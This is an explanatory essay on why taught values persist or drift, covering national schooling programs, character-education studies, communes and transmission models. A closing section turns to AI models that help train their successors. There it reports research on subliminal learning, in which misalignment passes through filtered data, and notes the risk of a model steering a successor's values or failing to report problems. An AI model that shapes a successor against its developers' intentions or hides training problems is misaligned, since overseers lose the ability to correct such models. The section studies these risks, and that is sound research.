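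A monopoly on information seems less important than one might expect. The Nazis silenced nearly all their opponents, but only until 1945, and the effect of their schooling was still visible decades after opposing views became official. Chinese students could find other views online, and the new textbooks influenced those who followed foreign media about as much as those who didn't. Whether everyday experience contradicts the lesson may matter more. After the Holocaust, very few Germans had Jewish neighbors who might have changed their minds, whereas East Germans could see that socialism was not overtaking the West.

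Exams help to get the material taught and learned. China rewrote the guidelines for its college entrance exam to match the new textbooks, so teachers could not ignore the books. But higher stakes for individual students added little to the books' effect. Politics counted for much less in admission for science students than for humanities students, yet the books changed both groups' views of government by about the same amount. East Germany also graded its pupils on civics, but they stopped believing what they were taught.

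The two studies differ most in how long after schooling the surveys took place. The German surveys came 51 and 61 years after the program ended and show that a small minority kept an extreme belief for life. The Chinese survey shows a moderate change in a larger group soon after school. The Peking University respondents are now in their thirties, and researchers could learn a lot by asking them the same questions again.

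## Character education in American schools under controlled tests

In the late 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and keep things for themselves, and secretly recorded what they did. The German and Chinese studies relied mainly on survey answers, but Hartshorne and May could compare what children said about cheating with whether they cheated, and they found little relationship between the two. Eighty years later, the US government randomly assigned schools to seven character programs or to none, and found that pupils in the program schools behaved no better than pupils in the other schools.

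### The hidden tests

In 1918 a businessman offered $20,000 for the best method of character education in public schools, and a plan from Iowa won. According to Fairchild (2006), most American school systems required some kind of character program by the end of the 1920s. Their teachers generally assumed that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere too.

Hartshorne and May tested that assumption in the Character Education Inquiry, which John D. Rockefeller paid for. They published it in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. For the first volume, on deceit, they tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. They later tested smaller groups for generosity and self-control.

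- Each child got a box of puzzles with a dime in it, apparently left over from another puzzle, and later returned the box to a pile at the front. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seat, so they knew who had kept the dime.
- Each child received a case of pencils and other small things as a present, and could put any of them in an envelope for children who had none. Hidden marks showed who had given what.
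- Each child had a small safe on the desk during a long written test, with orders not to touch it yet and a penny inside for anyone who opened it. The examiner checked the dial six times.

The most reliable way to catch cheating was to let pupils mark their own work. Suppose a pupil called Ruth takes the researchers' 120-question multiple-choice vocabulary test and chooses "rigorous" as the meaning of "astute". The examiner collects the papers, and the researchers copy every answer overnight. At a later lesson, Ruth gets her unmarked paper back with an answer key, and the examiner takes no notice of the class. Using the key, she changes "rigorous" to "shrewd" and fills in six answers she had left blank. Her paper now has 71 right answers and the copy has 64, so the researchers count seven answers as cheating.

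This method leaves little doubt. Hartshorne and May had earlier given pupils sitting next to each other slightly different papers, so that copied answers would be wrong, but they gave that up because they often couldn't tell whether a pupil had copied or just made a mistake.

### Knowing that cheating is wrong

The researchers also asked children for their moral opinions. In one question, Helen notices that nearly everyone in her class is cheating on a test, so she cheats too. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May (1927) compared the answers of 358 pupils with their conduct. 322 pupils said Helen was wrong, and 235 of those, or 73 percent, had themselves cheated. Only ten said she was right, and half of those had not cheated.

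Pupils in East Germany had political reasons to give the approved answer, but these children had little to fear, and many of them may have meant what they said about Helen. A child can sincerely believe that cheating is wrong and still change an answer when the key is on the desk. Researchers can't distinguish that child from one who never cheats by questionnaire alone, so a program may improve questionnaire answers without changing conduct.

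Most of the moral knowledge tests showed a closer relation to cheating for whole classrooms than for individual pupils. The strongest case was a test of what a pupil should do in situations such as having a lunch stolen. Among 457 pupils, scores on this test had a correlation of only −0.18 with cheating, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Across their 16 classrooms, the correlation between the average score and the average amount of cheating was −0.80, and it was still −0.73 after the researchers allowed for intelligence. One other test had a slight correlation in the opposite direction.

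Hartshorne and May concluded that something about the group, perhaps the teacher, the school or a tradition among the pupils, affected both what its members said and what they did. Family background is another possible cause, since children from better-off homes cheated less and classmates often came from the same neighborhood. If the group was responsible, a child who moved to a worse class might soon cheat more, and they thought good conduct that depended on the group could "hardly be regarded as growth in character".

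The Inquiry also found that members of organizations that claimed to teach honesty deceived about as much as non-members. Children enrolled in Sunday school behaved somewhat better than others, and pupils at progressive schools cheated less than those at most conventional ones. The children were not randomly assigned, however, so the parents who chose Sunday school may have produced that difference themselves. The researchers wrote that the usual ways of teaching ideals "probably do little good and may do some harm". But they found that suitable teaching could make pupils help one another more, at least for a time.

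### How consistent is a child's honesty?

A child who cheated on one kind of test often behaved honestly on another. The correlation between any two of the deception tests was typically only about 0.2. At that level, about 56 percent of the children in the more honest half of a class on one test would also be in the more honest half on the other, compared with 50 percent by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that there was no general trait of honesty for schools to develop. They thought children learned separate habits for separate situations, so a lesson about exams would not change how they behaved in the dime test.

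Later psychologists answered that a single test is a poor measure of anyone. One question on a mathematics exam also predicts another question badly, but the whole exam predicts the next exam well. If every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, then two sets of *k* such tests should have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.56 between sets of five tests, 0.71 between sets of ten and 0.83 between sets of twenty. J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley made this case for combining tests in 1983, using the Character Education Inquiry's own results. Single tests of generosity or helpfulness correlated with each other at about 0.2, but the five tests combined correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation for such conduct among teachers and classmates.

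Both sides can be right, because a long record shows which children are more honest on the whole but only weakly predicts what one of them will do with a dime tomorrow. The reply also doesn't show that the lessons worked, since children can differ consistently for reasons other than school. Hartshorne and May thought that any consistency their pupils showed predated the fifth grade, and it barely grew between then and the eighth.

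### Seven programs in 84 schools

The Inquiry compared children in and out of programs without a randomly chosen control group. In the Social and Character Development trial, which the US Department of Education published in 2010, researchers randomly assigned 84 elementary schools in six states to adopt one of seven programs or carry on as usual. They followed more than 6,000 pupils from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007.

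The programs included Positive Action, Second Step and Love in a Big World. The last gave pupils 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control, along with assemblies and service projects.

Researchers for the Institute of Education Sciences' *Social and Character Development (SACD) Research Program National Evaluation* measured 20 outcomes covering social and emotional skills, behavior, schoolwork and how pupils saw their school. They did not plant dimes to test pupils' honesty, but used school records and reports from children, teachers and caregivers.

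With so many outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if a program has no effect. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) counted the significant effects, and the table compares that count with the number expected by chance alone.

| Comparison | Effects tested | Expected by luck | Found |
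|---|---|---|---|
| All programs together, each year | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Each program, each year | 420 | 21 | 16 |
| Each program, growth over three years | 126 | 6 | 6 |
| By gender, each year | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| By pupils' initial risk, each year | 270 | 14 | 41 |

Of the 16 effects of single programs, nine were good and seven were bad. Of the six effects on growth, two were good and four were bad. Love in a Big World seemed to make pupils more altruistic in its first year. By the third year that gain had disappeared, and its pupils were less engaged in learning and felt less safe at school than pupils in the control schools. The program may have backfired, but with 60 comparisons for each program, these differences could easily be due to chance.

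### What the trial could have missed

The control schools taught character too. Sparks (2010), in *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study*, reports that 68 to 72 percent of teachers in the program schools used activities aimed at a character goal, compared with 20 to 36 percent in the control schools. An investigator in Buffalo told On Board (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010) that schools there had strategies in common whether or not they were in the study.

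The use of similar activities in control schools would shrink the measured effect but not erase it. Suppose such activities raise a pupil's behavior score by 10 points wherever a teacher uses them. If 70 percent of teachers use them in program schools and 28 percent in control schools, the averages rise by 7 and 2.8 points, and the trial shows a gain of 4.2. The trial also compared the program with what schools already do, which is the choice a head teacher faces when deciding whether to buy it.

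Averages may also hide effects. Mark Greenberg, who studied one of the programs, pointed out that if 80 percent of pupils start with no behavior problems, a program has little to improve. A gain of 10 points among the other 20 percent would raise the average by only 2. The last row of the table gives this some support, because effects appeared among pupils at different levels of risk about three times as often as expected by chance. But effects on related outcomes tend to cluster, and a significant effect can be harmful. Ruby and Doolittle still concluded that the programs had not improved outcomes for any particular subgroup. Ruby told Sparks that the local research teams had agreed to the design in advance and had expected the programs to help everyone.

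Brian Flay, who led the Positive Action research in Illinois, said three years was too short in poor neighborhoods. He had followed pupils to the eighth grade and found less bullying and substance abuse among those who stayed in the program. However, pupils who stay at one school that long probably have more settled lives than those who leave. Flay is also married to the founder of Positive Action. But an earlier study of the program in Hawaii had met the Education Department's standards and found better behavior and schoolwork.

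### Why other reviews find gains

Reviews of social and emotional learning, which teaches children to manage their feelings and get along with others, are much more favorable. A 2011 meta-analysis from CASEL, an organization that promotes such teaching, pooled 213 programs and found better social skills, better behavior and a gain of 11 percentile points in academic achievement. Christina Cipriano and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2023 from 424 studies in 53 countries.

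Part of the gap comes from which studies reviews include. Berkowitz, Bier and McCauley (2016), in *Effective Features and Practices that Support Character Development*, explain that they accepted studies without random assignment because too few character programs had passed the stricter test. Their earlier search had found 33 effective programs, but they were looking for successes, and small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished.

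Much of the evidence in these reviews also comes from pupils' questionnaires and teachers' ratings. A pupil who has spent a year hearing about empathy knows which answer is expected, as the children who condemned Helen did. Teachers who have delivered a program may see improvement because they hope for it. The government's trial relied heavily on the same kinds of report, and its teachers knew which schools had the programs, so this bias should have produced gains there too. Its null result is therefore harder to dismiss. Self-reports can also understate a program's effect, if children who learn more about kindness start to judge themselves more strictly.

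Some programs do harm. In an Australian trial that Lauren Harvey and colleagues published in 2023, more than a thousand teenagers either took a course in handling emotions, adapted from a psychological therapy, or had their usual classes. Afterward, those who took the course were more anxious and depressed than the others and got on worse with their parents. The course taught well-being rather than honesty or duty, but schools had given it to everyone in the belief that it could only help.

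### What the staff pass on

A program's designers write the lessons, but what pupils experience depends on their teacher. Two teachers could truthfully report that they had taught the same lesson, even if they taught it differently and set different examples. One might spend an hour on a story about honesty and then admit to the class that she lost their homework, while another might read the story aloud in the last ten minutes before lunch and then blame the pupils for homework she lost herself.

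Sparks reports that teachers in the program schools of the government's trial used more character activities but did not change their attitudes or their own habits, such as modeling polite behavior or giving pupils a say in decisions. If children learn how to behave mainly from the group around them, as Hartshorne and May suspected, the teachers' habits may matter more than the activities.

Delivery also varied from school to school. Teachers tend to give more of a program's lessons in schools they consider open to new ideas, and training is often brief. In one trial of Positive Action, staff got two or three hours at the start of each year. Schools that delivered the programs well did no better, so uneven delivery does not seem to explain the null result. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the trials did not randomly assign schools to good or poor delivery.

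Berkowitz and colleagues report a more basic objection, that character education works only when the principal champions it and the staff embrace it, which researchers cannot assign at random. But researchers could limit a trial to schools whose principals want a program, then choose at random which start now and which wait three years. Such a trial would show what a program adds where the staff believe in it, but not what to expect when a government requires every school to teach one, as Japan and East Germany did.

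## How fast and why values drifted across the cases

Programs to engineer successors' values lasted for very different lengths of time. Lake Village gave up its planned society within months, while Japanese schools used the Imperial Rescript for 55 years. The table gives years from the start of each program. A departure is the earliest recorded change in belief or practice away from what the program's makers wanted. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

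| Case and start | Intended values | Years to first departure | Years to abandonment or collapse | Who changed the meaning | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Oaks, 1967 | Cooperation and equality through behaviorism | Under 1 | About 9 (variable credits) | Founders, then recruits | Shared income, equal credit, labor accounts |
| Lake Village, 1971 | Cooperation through planned reinforcement | Under 1 | Under 1 | Founders | A small household in 1999 |
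| Dandelion, 1975 | Cooperation under a behavior code | ? | 5–9? | ? | ? |
| Los Horcones, 1973 | Cooperation, equality, sharing, nonviolence | 4 (form of government only) | Not by year 26; later ? | Members, by agreement | Values and method, to 1999 |
| Sunflower House, 1969 | Fair shares of housework | None known? | Not by year 30 | Nobody known? | The work system |
| Kibbutz children's houses, 1920s | Putting the group first | About 50? | About 75 | Parents raised in them | Common property, equal incomes for some years |
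| Japan's Rescript, 1890 | Family virtues, respect for law, loyalty | Under 1 | 55 | Education ministry and its commentators | Moral lessons, revived in 1958 |
| Soviet Moral Code, 1961 | Communism, honesty, conscientious work | ? | 30 | Komsomol officials and members? | Support for free health care and education? |
| East German schooling, 1959 | Socialist conviction, loyalty to the state | 16–20? | 30 | Nobody; doctrine stayed fixed | Atheism, support for state welfare |
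| Singapore's Religious Knowledge, 1984 | Honesty, respect for religions | 2? | 5 | Ministry and religious groups | Most of the same virtues, in a new subject |
| Nazi schooling, 1933 | Antisemitism, racial ideology | ? | 12 | Nobody known? | Extreme antisemitism in a minority |
| China's textbooks, 2004 | Trust in government, doubt about free markets | None measured | 13–15? | Education ministry? | Trust in government, up to 4 years after school |
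| American character programs, 2004 | Honesty, kindness, self-control | No clear gain to lose | 3 (end of trial) | ? | Nothing measurable |

The communes seem to have changed fastest, partly because their members watched one another closely and so were more likely to notice changes. A quarrel over planners was described in a magazine, whereas nobody independently surveyed Soviet youth for decades after 1961. In East Germany the first measured fall came after 1975, but the figures begin only in 1970, so they would not show any earlier fall.

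How quickly a program collapsed is a poor guide to how long a value can last. The programs in Japan and Nazi Germany ended because those countries lost the Second World War. Singapore's government dropped its course before anyone knew whether it made pupils more honest.

### A formula for retention

Suppose a share *p* of one generation holds a value. The retention rate, *r*, is the share of those holders whose successors also hold it. Some successors of non-holders acquire the value elsewhere, from neighbors, books or friends, and *s* is the share who do. In the next generation, the share of holders is

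p′ = rp + s(1 − p)

The share stops changing when p′ equals p. Setting them equal gives p = rp + s − sp, or p(1 − r + s) = s, so the resting point is

p* = s / (1 − r + s)

Suppose r is 0.9 and s is 0.1 in the farming village with the common purse. If all the founders believe in the purse, so do 90 percent of their children, 82 percent of their grandchildren and 75.6 percent of their great-grandchildren. Belief eventually settles at 50 percent, even though nine in ten believers in each generation pass it on. The gap between the current share of believers and 50 percent shrinks each generation to r − s, or 0.8, of its previous size.

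What happens outside believers' homes can matter more than how well believers pass on their belief. If r is 0.8 and s is 0.6, belief settles at 75 percent. If s is zero, belief eventually dies out unless every believer passes it on.

Slow early change doesn't show where belief will end up. With r at 0.99 and s at 0.01, the resting point is again 50 percent, but belief takes about 34 generations to get halfway there. One generation, as at Los Horcones, is too short to tell a stable value from a slowly declining one.

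At Twin Oaks most successors were adult strangers, whose views did not depend on whose place they took, so r equals s and the formula reduces to p′ = s. Without effective teaching, a commune that replaces all its members ends up with the values of the people who apply. The same turnover could therefore sharply reduce belief in one value and barely affect another. To take invented figures, if everyone started out believing in both behaviorism and equality, a fifth of the members left each year, and 5 percent of newcomers believed in behaviorism and 90 percent in equality, then after five years about 36 percent of members would believe in behaviorism and 93 percent in equality.

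The rates r and s must have changed in East Germany. If they had stayed the same and belief had started high, the largest drop would have come first and later ones would have been smaller. Instead, the share of East German apprentices who believed that socialism was winning worldwide fell by 16 points in the decade to 1985 and by 44 points in the next four years.

### Learners who fall back on their expectations

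The formula doesn't explain where r and s come from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives them from an account of how people learn. The paper is about languages, but its mathematics applies to anything people infer from one another's behavior.

In iterated learning, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish assume that the learners are Bayesian, which means they start with a prior, the probability they give to each belief before seeing evidence, and raise or lower it according to how well that belief explains what they see. Each learner then samples a belief, picking one at random in proportion to these new probabilities, so a belief with a probability of 80 percent gets picked 80 percent of the time.

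Suppose that villagers are either sharers, who share nine times out of ten, or keepers, who share one time in ten. Each child starts with a prior of 30 percent for sharing and watches one adult on one occasion. If the adult shares, the child becomes a sharer with probability

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

If the adult keeps, the child becomes a sharer with probability about 0.05. Because sharers occasionally keep and keepers occasionally share, the probability that a child becomes a sharer is r = 0.72 after watching a sharer and s = 0.12 after watching a keeper. In a village that starts with only sharers, the proportion of sharers falls to 72 percent after one generation, then to 55 and 45. It eventually settles at 30 percent, which is the children's prior.

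Griffiths and Kalish proved that such chains always drift to the prior, whatever the founders believed, because the prior affects every generation and the founders' example directly reaches only the next one. Better evidence slows the drift without changing where it ends. If each child watched the adult on five occasions, 93 percent would still be sharers after three generations, but the share would keep falling toward 30 percent.

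A prior includes everything that makes a belief easier or harder to adopt, whether innate or learned. For a newcomer to Twin Oaks, it included whatever they had already learned from American society about sharing and about psychologists. Kalish (2007) also tested the prediction in an experiment where people passed on a relationship between quantities, and the results confirmed it.

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and learn in the same way. Each learns from one predecessor, or from a randomly chosen member of a large population, and knows how often people with each belief behave in each way. The proof also assumes that any belief can eventually give way to any other, if only through mistakes.

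The result also changes if learners always adopt the likelier belief instead of sampling. With any prior between 10 and 90 percent, each child in the example would then copy the single act they saw. That makes r 0.9 and s 0.1, as for the common purse, and half the village ends up as sharers. With a prior below 10 percent, sharing disappears in one generation, because seeing one act of sharing isn't enough evidence to outweigh the prior. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that a wide range of priors can lead such learners to the same resting point.

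Real successors also learn from the world around them. Perfors and Navarro (2011) showed in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* that if the things people see make some languages more plausible than others, the language a chain of learners ends up with depends on those things as well as on the learners' prior. In their experiment, people learned made-up words for 36 squares, and each person's answers became the next person's lesson. The words came to distinguish small from large when the squares fell into two clear groups by size, and dark from light when they fell into two groups by shade. The experiment had only two chains of 20 people for each set of squares, but all of them went the expected way.

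East German apprentices could also compare what their teachers said with what they saw at work. Japanese pupils had a text that never changed, so they didn't depend entirely on the previous generation's memory of it, but the ministry chose the explanations they read with it, and those changed over time.

### Parents who push back

None of these learners has parents who care what they end up believing. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) model parents who want their children to be like them and decide how much effort to put into making them so. They call this motive "imperfect empathy" because the parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values.

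A parent passes on a value directly with probability *d*. If that fails, the child copies a random member of society. The retention rate for a value that a share p of society holds is then

r = d + (1 − d)p

Parents without the value pass on their own with probability *d′*, so s = (1 − d′)p. Substituting both into the retention formula gives

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(d − d′)

The value spreads whenever d is larger than d′, meaning that its holders are more successful at teaching their children than other parents are.

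Parents in a minority have more reason to teach their child their own value. If the child copies a stranger instead, the child will probably pick up the majority's value, so majority parents can rely more on society. Suppose each parent's chance of passing on their value directly is half the share of society that disagrees with them. If sharers make up 10 percent of the village, their chance is 45 percent and the keepers' is 5 percent, so in one generation the sharers grow to 13.6 percent. The two groups eventually settle at 50 percent each. If the sharers cared three times as much as the keepers about having children like themselves, the sharers would settle at 75 percent.

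But minorities don't always recover. Bisin and Verdier (2026) explain in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* that if parents put a fixed effort into teaching their values, the group that tries harder eventually takes over completely. A minority can also die out if a parent's teaching works only when the child meets someone else with the same value.

### Testing the model on America's German-language bans

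The model suggests that minority parents will do more at home when a school stops supporting their culture. *Backlash*, by Vasiliki Fouka of Stanford University, tests this on the language laws passed in the United States after it entered the First World War. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, including private ones. Indiana and Ohio specifically named German in their 1919 laws.

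Fouka compared the sons of German immigrants in border counties of Indiana and Ohio with those across the border in Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such bans. She also compared boys who were of school age under the bans with men who had already left school. Of 30,987 men and boys in the 1920 census, she traced 14,593 to the 1930 or 1940 census. For military service, she linked army enlistment records from the four states to the 1930 census.

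The bans made the affected men about 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War, a large effect given that only about 13 percent of the younger men volunteered. The men also gave their children names that were more German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

The result for marriage is less certain. The 2016 working paper estimated that the bans made men 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry someone of German descent, but SIOE's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, a summary of the research, puts the increase at about 1 point from a base of 40 percent. Fouka also reassigned the bans at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large as hers. This check supported every result except the one for marriage. Many of the affected men were also too young to have married by 1930.

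Two further findings in *Backlash* fit the model well. The effect on names was stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, and in counties where more people were Lutheran. Lutheran churches were especially committed to teaching in German, so their members probably cared more about passing the language on. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) also presents direct evidence of compensation, comparing Sunday school enrollment and German-language church services in places with and without a ban.

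Families with only one German parent fit less well. They presumably cared less about German culture, and the bans did not make their sons choose more German names. But these sons' likelihood of volunteering fell about as much as it did for the sons of two German parents.

A bigger difficulty is that extra effort at home should only weaken a ban's effect rather than reverse it. To explain why the bans backfired, Fouka adds that children with a strong German identity reinforce it in one another. But that makes it harder to explain why the effect was stronger in counties with fewer Germans, where a child had fewer German friends. She answers that parents in those counties had already instilled a stronger identity. The boys may also have resented the ban, which could explain the backlash without any effort by their parents.

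Worse schooling is an unlikely explanation, because the bans slightly increased the number of years these boys spent in school. General hostility to Germans is also unlikely, since Michigan campaigned against the German language about as fiercely as Ohio did.

Other language laws had different effects. SIOE reports that English-only laws had little average effect on whether immigrant children became fluent in English, stayed in school or served in the war. In Spain, VoxEU's *Education, language and identity* reports that compulsory teaching in Catalan strengthened regional identity and support for Catalanist parties. Many Catalan parents already wanted what the schools were teaching, so they had no reason to work against it.

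East German atheism is harder to reconcile with the model. Christians were a minority by the 1980s, so under the model they should have been working hard to pass on their faith, yet atheism outlasted the state. However, many parents by then had no faith to pass on.

### Which causes fit which cases

Rival sources of values help explain what happened in East Germany and among German Americans. But exposure to other views is often not enough, as the evidence on Western television in East Germany and foreign media in China showed. Rival sources seem to weaken taught values most when people can check for themselves what they were told.

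The loss of teachers matters most in small groups. Dandelion lost all five founders and its behaviorism faded, while Los Horcones kept four of its seven and was still behaviorist after 26 years. The loss of teachers doesn't explain Lake Village, where Roger Ulrich was still living in 1999, long after the others had dropped his plan. It also doesn't explain East Germany, where belief collapsed while the civics lessons hardly changed.

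New recruits can explain drift only in groups that people join by choice, and even there they don't explain all of it. The quarrel over planners at Twin Oaks happened before most of the recruits arrived, and the work system at Sunflower House survived constant turnover.

An incentive to feign belief hides drift and can also speed it up. If the keepers in the village start sharing as often as the sharers to avoid trouble, children can learn nothing about adults' values by watching them. The children then fall back on their prior, and the proportion of sharers drops to 30 percent in one generation. Something like this may have happened to young people who watched their elders vote yes at Komsomol meetings. But people in Nazi Germany also had reason to feign belief, and some of the teaching there lasted a lifetime. The values of Twin Oaks members drifted even though they had no need to pretend.

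Leaders who controlled how a program was interpreted had the most obvious effect in Japan, where the ministry's commentaries and textbooks changed what a text required while its wording stayed the same. Singapore's ministry also decided which version of Buddhism pupils would study. East Germany's leaders had the same power but used it to keep the doctrine unchanged, and people stopped believing it. In Japan the official teaching changed, and pupils may have believed each new version. The power to interpret a program therefore explains changes in its aims better than it explains a loss of belief. Most models of cultural transmission leave such leaders out, although *Cultural Transmission and Religion* discusses the influence of religious leaders and institutions.

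Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of these five causes. Each cause can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and some causes nearly always occur together. At Twin Oaks, for example, founders left as people with other interests arrived. To tell which mattered more, researchers would need a commune whose founders left but whose recruits shared their beliefs, or one whose founders stayed but whose recruits didn't share their beliefs.

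Training, leadership, family ties or the departure of dissenters could each have preserved the values of Los Horcones. The cases can't show which of these mattered, because no other community had some of them without the others. Among the larger programs, only East Germany's surveyed successive groups of young people with similar questions for long enough, while it was still running, to show when their belief began to fall.

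## How AI models pass values to their successors

Older AI models now help train newer ones by writing training examples, grading the new models' answers and doing some of the research that determines how training works. Experiments show that a model can pick up a trait from an older model's data even when the data has nothing to do with that trait. When researchers followed traits over several generations, most faded or held steady. Traits grew reliably only when each model was a further-trained copy of the one before.

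### How a new model gets its values

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Each stage of training affects how the model responds when, for example, a user asks it to help hide a billing mistake from a customer.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The text includes examples of people admitting wrongdoing and of people hiding it, so a model with only this training might do either. Earlier models have written a growing share of the web's text, so they have some influence on the new model even at this stage.

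The developer then trains the model on sample conversations, many of them synthetic (written by an AI model). For example, the developer might give an older model its rules on honesty and have it write a thousand conversations in which an assistant refuses to deceive a customer and offers to draft an apology instead. The new model learns to produce similar replies.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The new model writes, say, eight answers to the same request, and a grader scores them. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The grader is often another language model, called a judge. In December 2022, Anthropic described an early version of this method, in which a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a written principle.

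Finally, whoever deploys the model can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation. These instructions change how the model behaves without changing its weights.

*Value Drifts* (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through training and found that training on sample conversations largely set their stances on topics such as climate change. Later training on preferred answers seldom changed those stances much. If larger models are similar, developers have more reason to worry about who writes the conversations than about who grades the answers.

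AI agents also do part of the research. An agent that monitors a training run can affect a successor without writing any of its training data, for example by failing to report a problem.

### The written target and its revisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training Claude, Anthropic's model. It lists several Claude models among its contributors, so older models helped to write the values for newer ones, as well as to train them toward those values.

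The constitution also says that Claude should not influence the training of any model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When it helps build a model, it should follow their intentions and not steer the model toward its own views or try to preserve its own traits. Claude should evaluate its copies and successors without special leniency. These rules address the risk of a model distorting its successor's values, but a model whose own values had drifted might not follow them.

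Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it had used the document in training. The version Anthropic published the following January is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Opus 4.5 had evidently learned much of the wording, but being able to recite it is only weak evidence that the model held those values.

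Both companies have changed their targets. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some based on the UN's declaration of human rights. The 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI revised it in February 2025 to put more emphasis on intellectual freedom, and in December 2025 to add principles for users under 18.

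A model that follows the new rules will seem to have drifted if a tester judges it by the old ones. Suppose a developer measures how often two models' answers comply with each version of its rules (the percentages are invented).

| Model | Complies with 2024 rules | Complies with 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 70 |
| New model, if training worked | 70 | 90 |
| New model, if its values drifted | 70 | 70 |

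A tester who used only the 2024 rules would find the same 20-point fall whether the target had changed or the model had drifted. Testing against both sets of rules distinguishes the two. So does testing only on the rules that appear in both versions, because the revision can't explain a fall in scores on those rules.

The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide gradual drift. If each generation moves 2 points from the one before, the tenth could be 20 points from the original. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring models that improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the first model.

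Published revisions don't show every change in a document's meaning. In Japan, the Imperial Rescript on Education kept its wording while the education ministry rewrote the textbooks that explained it. For an AI model, the closest equivalents to those textbooks are the synthetic conversations and the instructions to the judges, most of which developers don't publish.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

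Filtering synthetic data may not stop a model from passing its preferences to a successor. In a study posted in 2025 and published in Nature in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it loved a certain animal or tree, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. This student named its teacher's favorite more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favorite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time.

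Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code, and when the trait was misalignment, a tendency to act against the developers' intentions. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

An outside critic, Merve Hickok, suspected that some meaningful references had slipped through the filter. Cloud said in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

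The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, the version before this training. An invented model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why this matters. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*.

Someone trains a copy to like owls, which raises the weight *a* to 1. This teacher now also answers 1 to the number question, though nobody trained it on numbers. A student starts with both weights at zero and learns only to match the teacher's answer to that question. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the sum equally, so each rises to 0.5, which makes the student's liking for owls 0.5. In a model with a different base, liking for owls might depend on some third weight, which learning to answer 1 would leave unchanged.

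Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *t* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in the model's answers to the training questions. The teacher's answers then differ from the untrained student's by *Jt*. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

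s = ηJᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction if the trait affects the answers at all. It never moves in the opposite direction, whatever the questions are about, because a squared length can't be negative.

The theorem covers only one small step from a shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over many steps. The theorem also doesn't predict whether the student will move far enough for anyone to notice.

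Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Traits passed best with medium-sized add-ons and not at all when training changed every weight. The effect also depended on the prompt. With a suitable add-on, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13 percent when it had none, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model.

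These experiments used small open models, and it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 result has the same explanation. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the service as changing all of a model's weights. If that is right, subliminal learning can't be only a side effect of LoRA.

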